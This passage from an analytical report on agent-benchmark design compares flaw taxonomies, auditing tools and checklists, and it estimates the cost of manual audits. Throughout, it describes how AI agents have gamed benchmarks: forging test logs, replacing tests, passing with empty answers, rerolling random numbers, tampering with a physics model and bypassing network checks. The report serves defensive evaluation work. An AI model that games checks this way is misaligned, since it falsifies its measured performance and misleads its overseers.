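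Reward hacking exploits only the faults in the middle column, but honest agents can also benefit from these faults without trying to. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct patch. That is enough to change rankings, and by their account weak tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

Unlike the eight classes, this division is guaranteed to cover every false pass, because each one must break at least one of the two equivalences. But a reviewer must first decide what "success" means, which is not always obvious. Zhu and colleagues count τ-bench's do-nothing agent as a failure of task validity, because it succeeded without knowing the airline's rules. If success instead means recognising that the request is impossible and refusing it, the agent did not succeed, and passing it was a failure of outcome validity.

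The other division comes from Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, who sort faults by the part of the task that contains them:

- Instruction: the prompt is ambiguous, misleading or incomplete. For instance, it asks the agent to sort some records, but the test accepts only one order that the prompt never specifies.
- Environment: the software or files conflict with what the prompt assumes. The prompt might tell the agent to inspect the version history when the history is missing.
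- Evaluation: the tests are too narrow, too broad or aimed at the wrong thing, or the reference solution is wrong.

This is convenient for maintainers because it shows which file to edit, but it is less suited to finding exploits. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues define the categories with three examples, all of which are faults that make correct work fail, and their top severity level is for issues that make a task unsolvable. The scale has no obvious level for a task that anyone can pass without doing the work.

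In one of their examples, the defect is that the repository lacks the version history the task requires, whereas on SWE-bench the defect was that the history was included. A reviewer who checks only whether the environment supports the task will catch the missing history but may overlook the leak from the included one.

The next table applies the three divisions to some of the cases above. Several placements follow from the definitions and do not appear in the papers.

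| Case | Eight flaw classes | Validity | Part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes in SWE-bench's version history | Answers shipped with the test | Task | No clear place |
| Forged results in SWE-bench's log | Isolation failure, untrusted output or logic gap | Outcome | Evaluation |
| Do-nothing agent on τ-bench | Evaluation logic gap | Task or outcome | Evaluation |
| List of common answers on WebArena | Weak string matching | Outcome | Evaluation |
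| Tool missing that the prompt requires | None | Task | Environment |

The eight classes give the most specific advice for the exploitable cases and none for the last row, so a designer who used only these classes could release a secure but unfair benchmark.

A fourth approach is to classify what the agent did. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, uses categories such as selecting favourable runs, leaking benchmark data and fabricating evidence of results. These categories are useful for reading trajectories but less useful in a design review, because the agent has not yet acted. Unlike the eight classes, the scheme includes an "other / unclear" category.

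### Whether old classes cover new flaws

Wang and colleagues checked their eight classes against the same incidents they had drawn them from. If an incident had not fitted, they would have widened a class or added a ninth. The check therefore shows that every incident fits a class, but it gives no estimate of how many future flaws will fall outside the classes.

Broad classes make the problem harder to see, because almost any undeserved pass involves some "evaluation logic gap". In one Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, GPT-5.6 Sol kept altering its program until it drew favourable random numbers. The flaw that allowed this fits that class on a generous reading, but a reviewer looking for skipped checks and default passes could easily miss it. A flaw that fits a class in hindsight should count as covered only if the class would have led a reviewer to find it.

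The best reply to the objection is that software designers keep making the same few mistakes. When Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks, they found the same root causes again and again:

- Five benchmarks based the verdict on output that the agent controlled.
- Four ran text that the agent could influence as code.
- Five left answers where the agent could reach them.
- Seven gave the agent's container administrator rights and unrestricted internet access.

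These benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, desktop use and network management, and some, such as SkillsBench and FrontierSWE, are from 2026. If old causes keep turning up in new benchmarks, even an incomplete list of them is worth having.

However, the counts are not fully independent. FrontierSWE and SkillsBench both run on Harbor, a shared evaluation framework, and SWE-bench Pro follows the design of SWE-bench, so some of the recurring flaws were inherited. Inherited flaws are still a good reason to use a checklist, but the recurrence is weaker evidence that separate teams make the same mistakes.

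The search was also biased, because the automated auditor was told to look for each of the eight classes and to label every finding with one of them, with no "other" option. Even if such an audit shows that the known flaws are common, it cannot show that unknown ones are rare.

### A test on later incidents

A fairer test uses incidents that played no part in creating the classes. *BenchShield*, published four months after the eight classes, comes closest. It draws 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs on the benchmarks SkillsBench, ClawsBench (office work in simulated workspaces) and Terminal-Bench 3. Three annotators reviewed each trajectory, found reward hacking in 314, and recorded the sequence of faults each exploit used.

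The researchers then gave the tasks, without the trajectories, to their own system and to BenchJack, the auditor built on the eight classes. BenchJack ran in a mode that looks for flaws but does not build exploits. To compare the two, a reviewer who did not know the expected answers translated BenchJack's findings into *BenchShield*'s seven categories, which include the agent seeing protected information and the agent controlling something the verifier trusts. The table shows the share of recorded faults each system found at least once in five attempts. A fault counts in the "exact route" columns only if the system also named the route the exploit used.

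| Benchmark | BenchJack: right category | BenchJack: exact route | BenchShield: right category | BenchShield: exact route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 60% | 27% | 93% | 67% |
| ClawsBench | 94% | 56% | 100% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 48% | 16% | 80% | 43% |

The Terminal-Bench 3 row is the most informative because that benchmark came out in July 2026, two months after the eight classes. SkillsBench was among the ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues had already audited, and ClawsBench's twelve tasks are variants of one environment, which makes the category easy to get right. On Terminal-Bench 3, the newest benchmark, an audit guided by the eight classes pointed to about half of the faults in general terms and to one in six precisely.

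*BenchShield* attributes the gap to BenchJack's fixed catalogue of patterns. That explanation is incomplete, because the auditor can also overlook a fault that fits one of the classes. The translation rules suggest that such oversights are more common than faults that fit no class. Each of the seven categories can be reached from at least two of the eight classes, so none lies wholly outside the older scheme. The rules also give no credit for a general warning, such as a finding that the agent and the verifier share an environment, unless it shows a route to the score. A human reviewer might well follow up such a warning and find a route.

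The comparison was also made by *BenchShield*'s own developers, though two of them, Hao Wang and Dawn Song, had also worked on BenchJack. *BenchShield*'s categories come from past incidents too, including those in the BenchJack paper, so its better results do not show that drawing flaw classes from incidents is a bad idea.

Individual cases are more informative about coverage than the percentages. The annotators repeatedly found a design fault that was missing from *BenchShield*'s own list of enabling conditions, in which the verifier opened the agent's file in a format that can run code when opened. The older scheme already had a class for this fault, drawn from earlier incidents. Wang and colleagues list the fault in their auditor's instructions as a sign that the evaluator may execute the agent's input.

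In another task, the agent had to write a program that generates movements for a walking robot. The verifier gave the program access to the same physical model of the robot that it later used to check the movements. The submitted program changed that model to make the robot almost weightless, so nearly any movement would pass. The trick is new, but it worked because of a familiar flaw, the lack of isolation between the submitted program and the verifier.

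In a SkillsBench case, an agent wrote to a protected folder through the container's control service, which accepted requests from inside the container without authentication. The verifier rejected the result, so the agent gained nothing. The flaw fits the excessive permissions class well enough, but a designer could check every task file for excessive permissions and still miss it, because the service belongs to the harness and appears in none of those files.

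These cases suggest that the classes are broad enough to cover most new exploits, and that finding a fault is harder than classifying it. But there are too few cases to be sure, and nobody has yet tested this directly. A direct test would fix the definitions on a given date and have two reviewers independently sort incidents reported after that date, with "none of these" as an option. The reviewers would also record whether the class's definition would have led a designer to the fault.

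Such a test would need dozens of independent incidents. If 30 were checked and all fitted, the true share of misfits could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 incidents, again with all of them fitting. The incidents would also have to come from many different benchmarks. *BenchShield*'s 314 trajectories with reward hacking contain 419 separate exploits, but they come from only three benchmarks with fewer than 100 distinct tasks in total, so they amount to far fewer than 419 independent incidents.

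## What the checklists ask

Before releasing a benchmark, a designer needs questions to answer about that benchmark, which are more specific than classes of flaws. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) contains an early list of such questions for AI benchmarks in general. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist followed in July 2025 and the Agent-Eval Checklist in May 2026. Only the Agent-Eval Checklist is mainly about exploits.

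| | BetterBench | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Agent-Eval Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | General quality and usability | Whether the score reflects ability | Whether an agent can score without doing the task |
| Items | 46 | 43 | 30 |
| Marks per item | 0, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 or 1 | Yes or no |
| Combined result | Average for each stage of a benchmark's life | Average for each of three parts, and overall | None |

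### From general quality to security

Reuel and colleagues wrote 46 criteria to help people tell good benchmarks from bad ones. They drew on earlier work, including guidance from fields such as bioinformatics, and on interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. Fourteen of the criteria concern a benchmark's design, 11 its implementation, 3 its maintenance and the rest its documentation. A reviewer checks, for example, whether the benchmark's developers define the ability they want to test, report statistical uncertainty and name a contact person. Fully meeting a criterion earns 15 points, partly meeting it earns 10, and acknowledging the issue without addressing it earns 5.

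Resistance to cheating is not among the 46 criteria. Reuel and colleagues write that an ideal benchmark would have it, but they left out considerations that depend on context or that an outsider cannot easily verify. A few of the criteria are related to cheating. One gives credit for putting a unique marker in the test files, which lets model developers filter them out of training data, and another gives credit for reporting how well random guessing does. A benchmark can still score well on the criteria and be easy to exploit. AgentBench had the second-highest documentation score of the 24 benchmarks Reuel and colleagues assessed, but none of the criteria would have led a reviewer to the fault in its database tasks, where the verifier ran some answers as code.

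The Agentic Benchmark Checklist addresses exploitable design flaws more directly. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues built it around task validity and outcome validity, drawing on 17 agent benchmarks, known faults, research on software testing and their own experience. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* gives the wording of all 43 items, of which 20 cover outcome validity, 10 cover task validity and 13 cover reporting.

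The verifier determines which outcome items apply. SWE-bench Verified uses unit tests, so only two of the 20 apply to it. Someone should have checked the tests and measured their quality objectively, for example with code coverage. Ten apply to WebArena, which mixes text matching, a judging model and checks on the state of a website. The task items apply to every benchmark and include checks on tool versions, data left over from earlier runs and whether the agent can reach the answers. Several reporting items cover problems that the designer cannot remove. The designer should describe these problems, estimate their effect and explain how to interpret the scores despite them.

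Wang and colleagues wrote the Agent-Eval Checklist by turning each of their eight flaw classes into concrete checks. Its items are more specific than those in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has only one item on the security of judging models: the judge should resist adversarial inputs and reward hacking. The Agent-Eval Checklist has five, and each names a particular protection. Specific items are easier to answer, but a reviewer can answer yes to all five and still miss an attack they don't mention. A general item can cover new attacks, though the reviewer has to know what to look for.

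### The seven groups of the Agent-Eval Checklist

| Group | Items | Flaw classes it addresses | Representative item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Isolation failure; answers shipped with the test; trust in untrusted output | Run the evaluation code outside the agent's container |
| Input handling | 4 | Agent input executed by the evaluator | Check the agent's output against an expected format |
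| Judge robustness | 5 | Judge prompt injection | Mark where the agent's text begins and ends |
| Scoring robustness | 5 | Weak string matching | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Evaluation logic gaps | Run a null agent on every task |
| Sandbox permissions | 5 | Excessive permissions | Give the agent only the capabilities the task needs |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | None in particular | Attack the whole evaluation pipeline |

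The isolation items probably matter most. In their audits, Wang and colleagues found fewer isolation failures than some other flaws, but the isolation failures tended to affect every task at once. If the evaluation code runs outside the agent's container, the agent can't alter it by changing things inside the container. The verifier then receives the agent's work only as files, which the harness should copy out before inspecting them. Other items call for read-only test files and a check that nobody has changed the scoring scripts. That check helps only if the agent can't alter the program that runs it.

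Where the two sides have to share an environment, the group's fallback is to use operating system permissions to control what the agent can read and write. A literal reading of the first item can miss a flaw, as with SWE-bench. Its tests run in a fresh container, so a reviewer could reasonably answer yes, but the agent's patch can still forge the log. Wang and colleagues link only the isolation group to trust in untrusted output, yet none of its six items directly covers whether the agent's code could have produced the result that the verifier accepts. Designers would benefit from adding that question.

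The input items keep data from being executed as instructions. A parser for a data format can only return values such as numbers, text or lists, whereas a function that evaluates text as program code runs whatever code the text contains. In AgentBench's database tasks, a check that the answer was a list of values would have rejected the answers that the verifier ran as code. However, the four items are worded more narrowly than the flaw class they address. None mentions file formats that can run code when a program opens them, a fault that *BenchShield*'s annotators found repeatedly. The item on using proper parsers comes closest.

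When a model judges the results, markers around the agent's answer show where it begins and ends, and removing passages that resemble instructions leaves fewer for the judge to follow. Another item recommends showing the judge extracted claims or actions instead of the full trajectory, which gives the agent less opportunity to persuade it. The last of the five items, comparing the judge's verdict with a fixed rule where possible, is probably the most dependable because persuasive wording has no effect on a rule. This comparison might also have caught the wrong travel time that WebArena's judge accepted, an ordinary mistake that markers would not have prevented. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers ordinary mistakes better, with an item on evidence that the judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people.

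Requiring an exact match on short answers prevents an agent from passing by listing common answers, which worked on WebArena. It can also fail correct answers that are formatted differently, such as "1,000" when the reference solution is "1000", so another item in the scoring group covers commas, currency symbols and units. That item is one of the few on the checklist that mainly protect agents that solve the task legitimately.

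The logic group says that every kind of task should go through the full scoring process, someone should confirm that the checking functions actually run, and a null agent should score zero on every task. The null agent's result is easy to interpret because credit for an empty answer is almost always wrong. The exception is a task where the correct action is to change nothing, such as τ-bench's impossible bookings. For these tasks, the designer can require a positive sign of success, such as an explicit refusal.

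A null agent misses faults that only a non-empty answer can trigger. MLE-bench's scoring error arose with correctly formatted submissions containing values the metric could not process. An empty submission would presumably fail the format check first and score zero. A second agent that submits correctly formatted nonsense would be easy to run and would cover more of the scoring code.

The permission items limit how much an agent can exploit any other flaw. On SkillsBench, an agent without administrator rights would have found it much harder to replace the programs that the tests rely on. One recommendation is to set permissions task by task, because a few tasks in a mixed benchmark may need the internet or administrator rights, and a single setting for the whole benchmark would give every other task the same access.

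### Reading, running and attacking

The items look alike on the page but call for different kinds of work. Wang and colleagues do not sort them this way, and a few could go elsewhere, but a rough division looks like this:

| How the reviewer answers | Items | Example | What a "yes" establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code and settings | 26 | Are the answers absent from the agent's file system? | The design has this protection, if the reviewer read it correctly |
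| Running a null agent | 1 | Does an empty response score zero on every task? | No task gives credit for an empty response |
| Attempting an attack | 3 | Has somebody attacked the whole pipeline? | Somebody tried |

Besides the attack on the whole pipeline, the last row includes two smaller jobs from the scoring group. One is to test the answer-cleaning functions on inputs that should not match, and the other is to add hostile cases to the scorer's automatic tests.

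A reviewer can check most of the items by reading, so the checklist is usable before there is anything to run. But a protection can be present in the code and still not work. For example, a reviewer can see that a function removes instruction-like text from answers, but not how much gets past it. Measuring that requires testing the function with an attack, and no item in the judge group requires one.

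The Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes a fourth kind of work that the newer list lacks. It recommends a solver that can automatically complete every task, which shows whether the verifier accepts correct work. The solver should pass every task, so it complements the null agent, which should fail them all. Neither shows how the verifier scores an agent that is trying to cheat.

### Why a yes or no says little about an open-ended search

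For most items, a "yes" describes the benchmark, for example that the agent cannot access the answers. For the two items on adversarial testing, a "yes" describes something the reviewer did, and it is correct whether the testing was ten minutes of half-hearted attempts or three weeks of work by specialists.

Reviewers can truthfully tick the box after very different amounts of testing. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of finding a benchmark's exploit. A reviewer who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing it, while one who makes fifty has only about an 8% chance. The attacker's ability and access also matter, as the comparison by Zeng and colleagues showed.

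For one of the two items, the reviewer goes through the scoring code and asks of each input, "what if the agent controlled this?" The inputs form a finite list, so the reviewer can record who controls each one and what protects it, and somebody else can then check the list for gaps. The other item, an attack on the whole pipeline, is harder to define because it has no natural end. A useful record of the attack covers who or what attacked, what they could see, how many attempts they made on which tasks, and what they found.

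The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has the opposite problem. Its tenth task item requires that the implementation be "free of vulnerabilities that could be exploited to pass evaluations without completing tasks", which no search can establish. Zhu and colleagues recommend a much more modest check for this item, looking for odd results in trial runs, such as agents that succeed only on the hard tasks. They ticked the item for eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed, usually commenting that they had found no vulnerabilities. Three of the eight were SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and OSWorld, and Wang and colleagues later passed nearly all the tasks in each without solving them.

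So one list records only that a search took place, while the other records a conclusion no search could support. A better item would record the scope and result of the search.

### A worked example

Suppose a designer has written a benchmark of 50 spreadsheet tasks. In each task, the agent gets a workbook and a question, and saves its answer to a file. A grading script in the agent's container compares this file with the correct answer, which is stored beside the workbook. If the script runs into an error, the harness records a pass.

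An honest agent answers 20 of 50 tasks correctly and 18 incorrectly. On the other 12, it saves a file that the script cannot open, and the benchmark counts these as passes. The agent scores 64%, although it solved 40% of the tasks.

The first isolation item flags the script's location. The items on read-only files and unchanged scripts would probably get a "no" as well, since nothing stops the agent from editing the script. The second isolation item flags the stored answers, which an agent could use without tampering with anything. A script that runs in the agent's container needs the answers there too, at least during grading, so the designer should move both out of the container together.

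No checklist item covers the third fault, counting errors as passes, although MLE-bench has the same kind of evaluation logic gap. Running the null agent happens to expose the fault here. There is no answer file to open, so the script fails every time, each failure counts as a pass, and the null agent scores 50 out of 50. If the designer had handled missing files properly and overlooked only damaged ones, the null agent would have scored zero and the fault would have gone undetected.

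The designer might now leave out any task that ends in an error. The honest agent would then get 20 out of 38, or 53%, which is still too high. An agent could also raise its score by saving damaged files whenever it expected to be wrong. The scoring group includes an item against silently dropping failed or crashed tasks from the total. Counting errors as fails gives the correct result of 40%.

A fourth fault is that the harness allows unlimited submissions and reports after each one whether the answer passed. In ten of the tasks, the answer is a month, such as the one with the highest sales. An agent can pass all ten, which make up 20% of the benchmark, by guessing at most 12 times per task without opening the workbook. With one submission per task, guessing would pass fewer than one of the ten on average (10 × 1/12 ≈ 0.8).

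The Agent-Eval Checklist doesn't mention the number of submissions or the feedback between them, so the designer could repair the first three faults and answer yes to every item while this one remained. An attack on the whole pipeline might reveal it, depending on the attacker. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has an item on minimizing success by random guessing, but a reviewer might well consider only a single guess.

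| Fault | Agent-Eval Checklist | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | BetterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading script in the agent's container | Evaluation code outside the container | Only the general item on vulnerabilities | None |
| Answers beside the inputs | No answers in the agent's file system | Agent isolated from the correct answers | None |
| Errors count as passes | Null agent, if an empty answer causes an error | Results of a do-nothing agent | None directly |
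| Unlimited submissions with feedback | None by name | Guessing item comes close | None by name |

### Gate, score or disclosure

A completed checklist can serve as a requirement for release, a score, or a disclosure that readers interpret themselves. ddkang describes the Agentic Benchmark Checklist as a way for developers to troubleshoot problems or show that their work is thorough. Those aims can conflict because a developer who wants to show thoroughness has a reason to avoid finding too many problems.

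Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept only benchmarks that meet certain criteria or reach a minimum score. Mandatory criteria make sense for flaws that strengths elsewhere can't offset. For example, if an agent can write its own result, careful handling of currency symbols doesn't help. But some checklist items apply only "where possible" and others depend on the type of benchmark, so someone has to decide on exceptions. Mandatory criteria also give developers an incentive to answer "yes". This does little harm when anyone can check the answer, as with the location of a file, but it does more harm with adversarial testing, where developers can pass fastest by searching least thoroughly.

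A more basic problem with scores is that averaging hides the faults that matter most. *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, scores ten benchmarks. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, gets 80 out of 100 for task validity. It failed only two of the ten items, but the flaw behind them let an agent replace the tests and score 100% without solving anything.

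The overall score in that table is the mean of the three parts. Meeting one more task item adds 3.3 points and meeting one more reporting item adds 2.6, so publishing a human baseline raises the score almost as much as keeping the agent away from the answers. The Agent-Eval Checklist would have the same problem if somebody turned it into a score, because one "no" out of 30 would give 97% whether the missing protection was isolation or number formatting.

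Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that weighting all criteria equally lets developers pick the easy ones, but argue that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that meets none. That is a fair argument for documentation, where each improvement is useful by itself, but in security a single gap can make the other safeguards useless.

Disclosure keeps the detail that a score throws away. BetterBench's template has a space for a justification under every answer, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist goes further by asking for estimates of how much a known flaw matters. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries in which they put the share of wrong reference solutions at 11.65%. Suppose every verdict, pass or fail, has the same chance *e* of being wrong. An observed success rate *p* then corresponds to an expected true rate of

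*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

For an observed rate of 70%, this gives about 65%.

The same correction would not work for an exploit. The formula assumes that errors go in both directions and affect all agents equally. An exploit only turns fails into passes, and how often it does so depends on the agent. A designer therefore can't publish one figure at release that will correct the scores of later models. Disclosure also relies on people reading it, and far more people see a headline score than read the notes beneath it. Publishing unrepaired flaws also carries some risk, since blind attackers in the study by Zeng and colleagues benefited from descriptions of known exploits.

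The best approach is probably a mixture of requirements and disclosure. A few items should be required for release: the agent cannot alter the verdict or reach the answers, the verifier does not run the agent's text as code, and a null agent scores zero. If a coding benchmark cannot fully separate the agent's code from the tests, its designers would have to show what protects the verdict. For the remaining items, especially adversarial testing, designers should publish their checklist responses with the evidence behind them. A total score is less useful than either, because someone who sees 97% cannot tell which protection is missing.

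## Applying a checklist by hand: findings and costs

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives the most detailed record of people applying one of these checklists by hand. Its team applied the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten existing benchmarks. They started with benchmarks that eight large AI companies had used in model releases between January 2024 and March 2025, added winners of academic awards, and narrowed the list to 17 that test agents. From the open-source ones, they picked ten that covered a wide range of abilities and scoring methods. They gave a short reason for each mark and ran experiments to measure how much some of the faults mattered.

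### Ten benchmarks and one team

Zhu and colleagues publish the marks online as percentages of applicable items met. The last column of this table adds the effects on scores that the paper reports, some of which come from earlier work.

| Benchmark | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 100 | 90 | 92 | None |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69 | None |
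| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 100 | 60 | 54 | None |
| τ-bench | 50 | 100 | 46 | An agent that outputs the whole database scores 40% on airline tasks |
| OSWorld | 67 | 80 | 46 | One agent's score on browser tasks is 28 points too low |
| SWE-Lancer | 50 | 80 | 54 | An agent that replaces the tests scores 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 100 | 31 | Incorrect repairs pass 5.2% of tasks |
| BIRD | 50 | 60 | 46 | 11.65% of sampled reference solutions are wrong |
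| WebArena | 50 | 40 | 46 | Scores are 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench | 0 | 80 | 54 | The share of correct programs is 31 points too high |

All ten benchmarks lost marks for reporting, seven for outcome validity and seven for task validity. The effects in the last column are hard to compare because they measure different things.

The figures for SWE-Lancer and τ-bench are scores that an agent could get without doing the work. They show how wrong a score could be, but the error in published scores may be far smaller. They also depend on the choice of tasks. On τ-bench, the agent that outputs the whole database scores 40% on airline tasks but 9.6% on retail tasks, and the do-nothing agent scores 38% on airline tasks but 6% on retail tasks.

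The KernelBench figure is based on real results. The team took three generated programs for each task in the benchmark's first level, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws in them and write tests for those flaws, and checked the tests by hand. When they ran the tests on all the programs from an earlier study, the share counted as correct fell by 31 percentage points.

On OSWorld, by contrast, the error lowered scores. Thirteen of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked because the live websites they relied on had changed. The team estimated that this cut the score of the best open-source agent at the time by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the loss could be that large only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13 tasks, so the figure is better read as a maximum.

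### The CVE-Bench revision

Some of the same researchers also used the checklist to revise their own benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. An agent passes by achieving any of eight attack goals. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe two main repairs in *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

One goal is to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The verifier checked that something had contacted the server, but not whether it was the web application. In trial runs, an agent built on GPT-4o kept passing a fairly complex task of this kind, which seemed too good for that model. The developers found that agents were contacting the server themselves, over a network they shared with it. The server now accepts traffic only from the web application. This change affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%.

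The other repair concerned attacks that extract information from a database by making it pause whenever a guess is right. The verifier searched the database's log for the pause command. But the command appears in the log even if the database never executes it, so an agent could pass without extracting anything. Agents must now retrieve data from a particular column. The repair affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

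The developers also made smaller corrections. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and another had left an administrator's page open to anyone. The new version also generates the benchmark's secrets when it runs, because a future model might memorise the fixed values that were in the code.

*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the checklist paper, summarises the revision as a 33% reduction in overestimated performance. This figure is the fall of 32.5 percentage points from the database repair, rounded up. It is the largest fall from that repair, not the average, and it does not mean that the checklist removed a third of the overestimation.

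The reported falls in success rate probably don't describe the whole benchmark. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, so the database repair, which changed nine, can lower the overall success rate by at most 22.5 points, and the server repair, which changed three, by at most 7.5. Both reported falls exceed these limits. If they refer to the affected tasks only, the fall over all 40 tasks would be about 7 points for the database repair and less than 1 point for the server repair. Random differences between the runs before and after each repair may also have contributed to the falls.

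The comparison is good evidence that the repairs mattered and weaker evidence for the checklist. The people who applied the checklist had also written it and the benchmark, and no second team tried the same job without a checklist. The paper and the blog post also credit different checklist items. For the server, the paper credits the item on having a solver that can complete every task, while the blog post credits the item on looking for vulnerabilities in pilot runs. For the database, the paper credits the item on covering every state that success can produce, while the blog post credits the item on making state checks complex enough. The pilot runs seem to have helped most in the server case, and a careful team might have done them without a checklist. Still, a checklist is useful if any of its items gets people to look at their pilot runs.

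The revision of CVE-Bench may not have fixed every flaw. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports unclear instructions in the benchmark, such as a goal of modifying the database "as much as possible". It is unclear whether the runs studied used the revised version, and vague goals mostly make a benchmark unfair rather than exploitable.

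### Agreement, missed flaws and hours

A direct test of whether reviewers notice flaws would measure how often two of them agree, how many flaws they miss and how long they take. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports none of these figures. There are also none for people using the Agent-Eval Checklist, since Wang and colleagues used BenchJack for their audits.

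Reuel and colleagues also assessed benchmarks by hand. When they applied BetterBench to itself to check that it was usable, they marked the item on human performance as not applicable because people do the assessing. That is a fair reading of the item, but it would also be useful to know how well they do it.

The reasons that Zhu's team published with their marks give some idea of how consistent the marking was:

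- A do-nothing agent can pass some tasks in both WebArena and τ-bench. WebArena lost its mark for being free of vulnerabilities because of this. τ-bench, where the do-nothing agent does much better, kept the mark, with the comment that there were no vulnerabilities.
- KernelBench and SWE-Lancer both lost the mark for keeping agents away from the answers. SWE-Lancer also lost the mark on vulnerabilities, but KernelBench kept it.
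- The main text says that WebArena's developers had not validated their judging model. The detailed report gives WebArena the mark for that item because they had.

As a result, τ-bench has full marks for task validity even though the paper uses it as an example of a benchmark that lacks task validity. These are small errors in a long appendix, and a second, independent reviewer would probably have caught most of them. Missed flaws are more serious, such as those in the three benchmarks that the team cleared and Wang and colleagues later broke.

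The closest thing to a study of human reviewers is work by Mohl and colleagues, who had five people grade about 1,500 trajectories against rubrics based on items from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The graders often had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a violation. In one CVE-Bench run, for example, the agent remembered a secret key built into the software it was attacking, and the grader was unsure whether that was a leak or fair use of public knowledge. The graders settled ambiguous cases together, so the final grades do not show how often two people working alone would differ. For planning, the researchers assumed that a person catches 80% of violations, but they did not measure this.

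Agreement between reviewers is not especially hard to measure. For *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two outside coders independently scored what a set of benchmarks measures, after a trial on two benchmarks exposed ambiguities in the scoring guide. Every score above zero required a supporting quotation and page number. The coders' Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were reading papers and documentation, and reviewers judging whether code is exploitable might agree less.

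Two independent reviews would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found, so the second reviewer's 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so they probably missed about 4. The real number missed would probably be higher, because a flaw that is hard for one reviewer to see tends to be hard for the other.

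### How the hours add up

Without measured hours, the cost of a manual audit has to be a matter of assumptions. Suppose a 30-item checklist has 25 items that a reviewer answers once for the whole benchmark, at 15 minutes each, and 5 that need a new answer for every task, at 5 minutes each. For a benchmark with 500 tasks:

- The benchmark-wide items take 25 × 15 = 375 minutes, or about 6 hours.
- The per-task items take 5 × 5 × 500 = 12,500 minutes, or about 208 hours.

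Five of the 30 items take up 97% of the time. One person would need more than five working weeks for the whole audit, and a second reviewer would double the hours. This estimate may be too low. Each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task received an average of three hours of human review, although not all of that time went into looking for exploits. At that rate, 500 tasks would take 1,500 hours.

The effort also grows with every benchmark and every revision. With the assumed figures, checking ten benchmarks of this size would take about 2,150 hours, and fully rechecking three later versions of each would bring the total to nearly 8,600. Rechecking only what has changed takes much less time. If a revision touches 50 of the 500 tasks, rechecking those tasks and all the benchmark-wide items would take about 27 hours. This works as long as the changes affect only those 50 tasks, but a change to the harness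 can affect all 500.

Reviewers can also save time by checking a random sample of tasks. Checking 50 tasks instead of 500 would cut the total time for per-task checks to 21 hours. A fault that affects every task will appear in the first one the reviewer opens, but a fault that affects only five of the 500 has about a 59% chance of being missed because none of those five are in the sample.

Some of the work also needs specialists. Stanford AI Lab calls a manual search for flawed questions "prohibitively expensive" and notes that most benchmarks are rarely revised after release. Its example is MMLU, a test of general knowledge with over 14,000 questions in 57 fields. At five minutes per question, one pass would take experts nearly 1,200 hours. On a benchmark of Thai exam questions, a native speaker noticed ambiguities and numerals that had been misread, which other reviewers could easily have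 missed even with translation tools.

The lab's remedy is to look for questions with odd patterns of right and wrong answers across many models, and to have experts read those first. On the benchmark where this method did best, out of nine, 84% of the flagged questions that experts checked were flawed. The method would save a lot of time, but it is of limited use before release because it needs results from many models. It is also designed to find ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors. An exploit that let every model pass a task would probably not produce an odd pattern.

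Spending a lot on a benchmark does not ensure that it is correct. More than 1,000 experts helped to develop Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes. After its release, researchers at FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. The money and effort went into creating the exam as well as checking it, so the case doesn't show what a review on that scale can achieve. The problems were also wrong answers rather than exploits, and a model gains from a wrong answer only if it gives the same one. The lesson applies best to the per-task items, because each task can have its own mistake. A reviewer who understands the harness can check the benchmark-wide items without being an expert in every subject.

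### Who should do the audit

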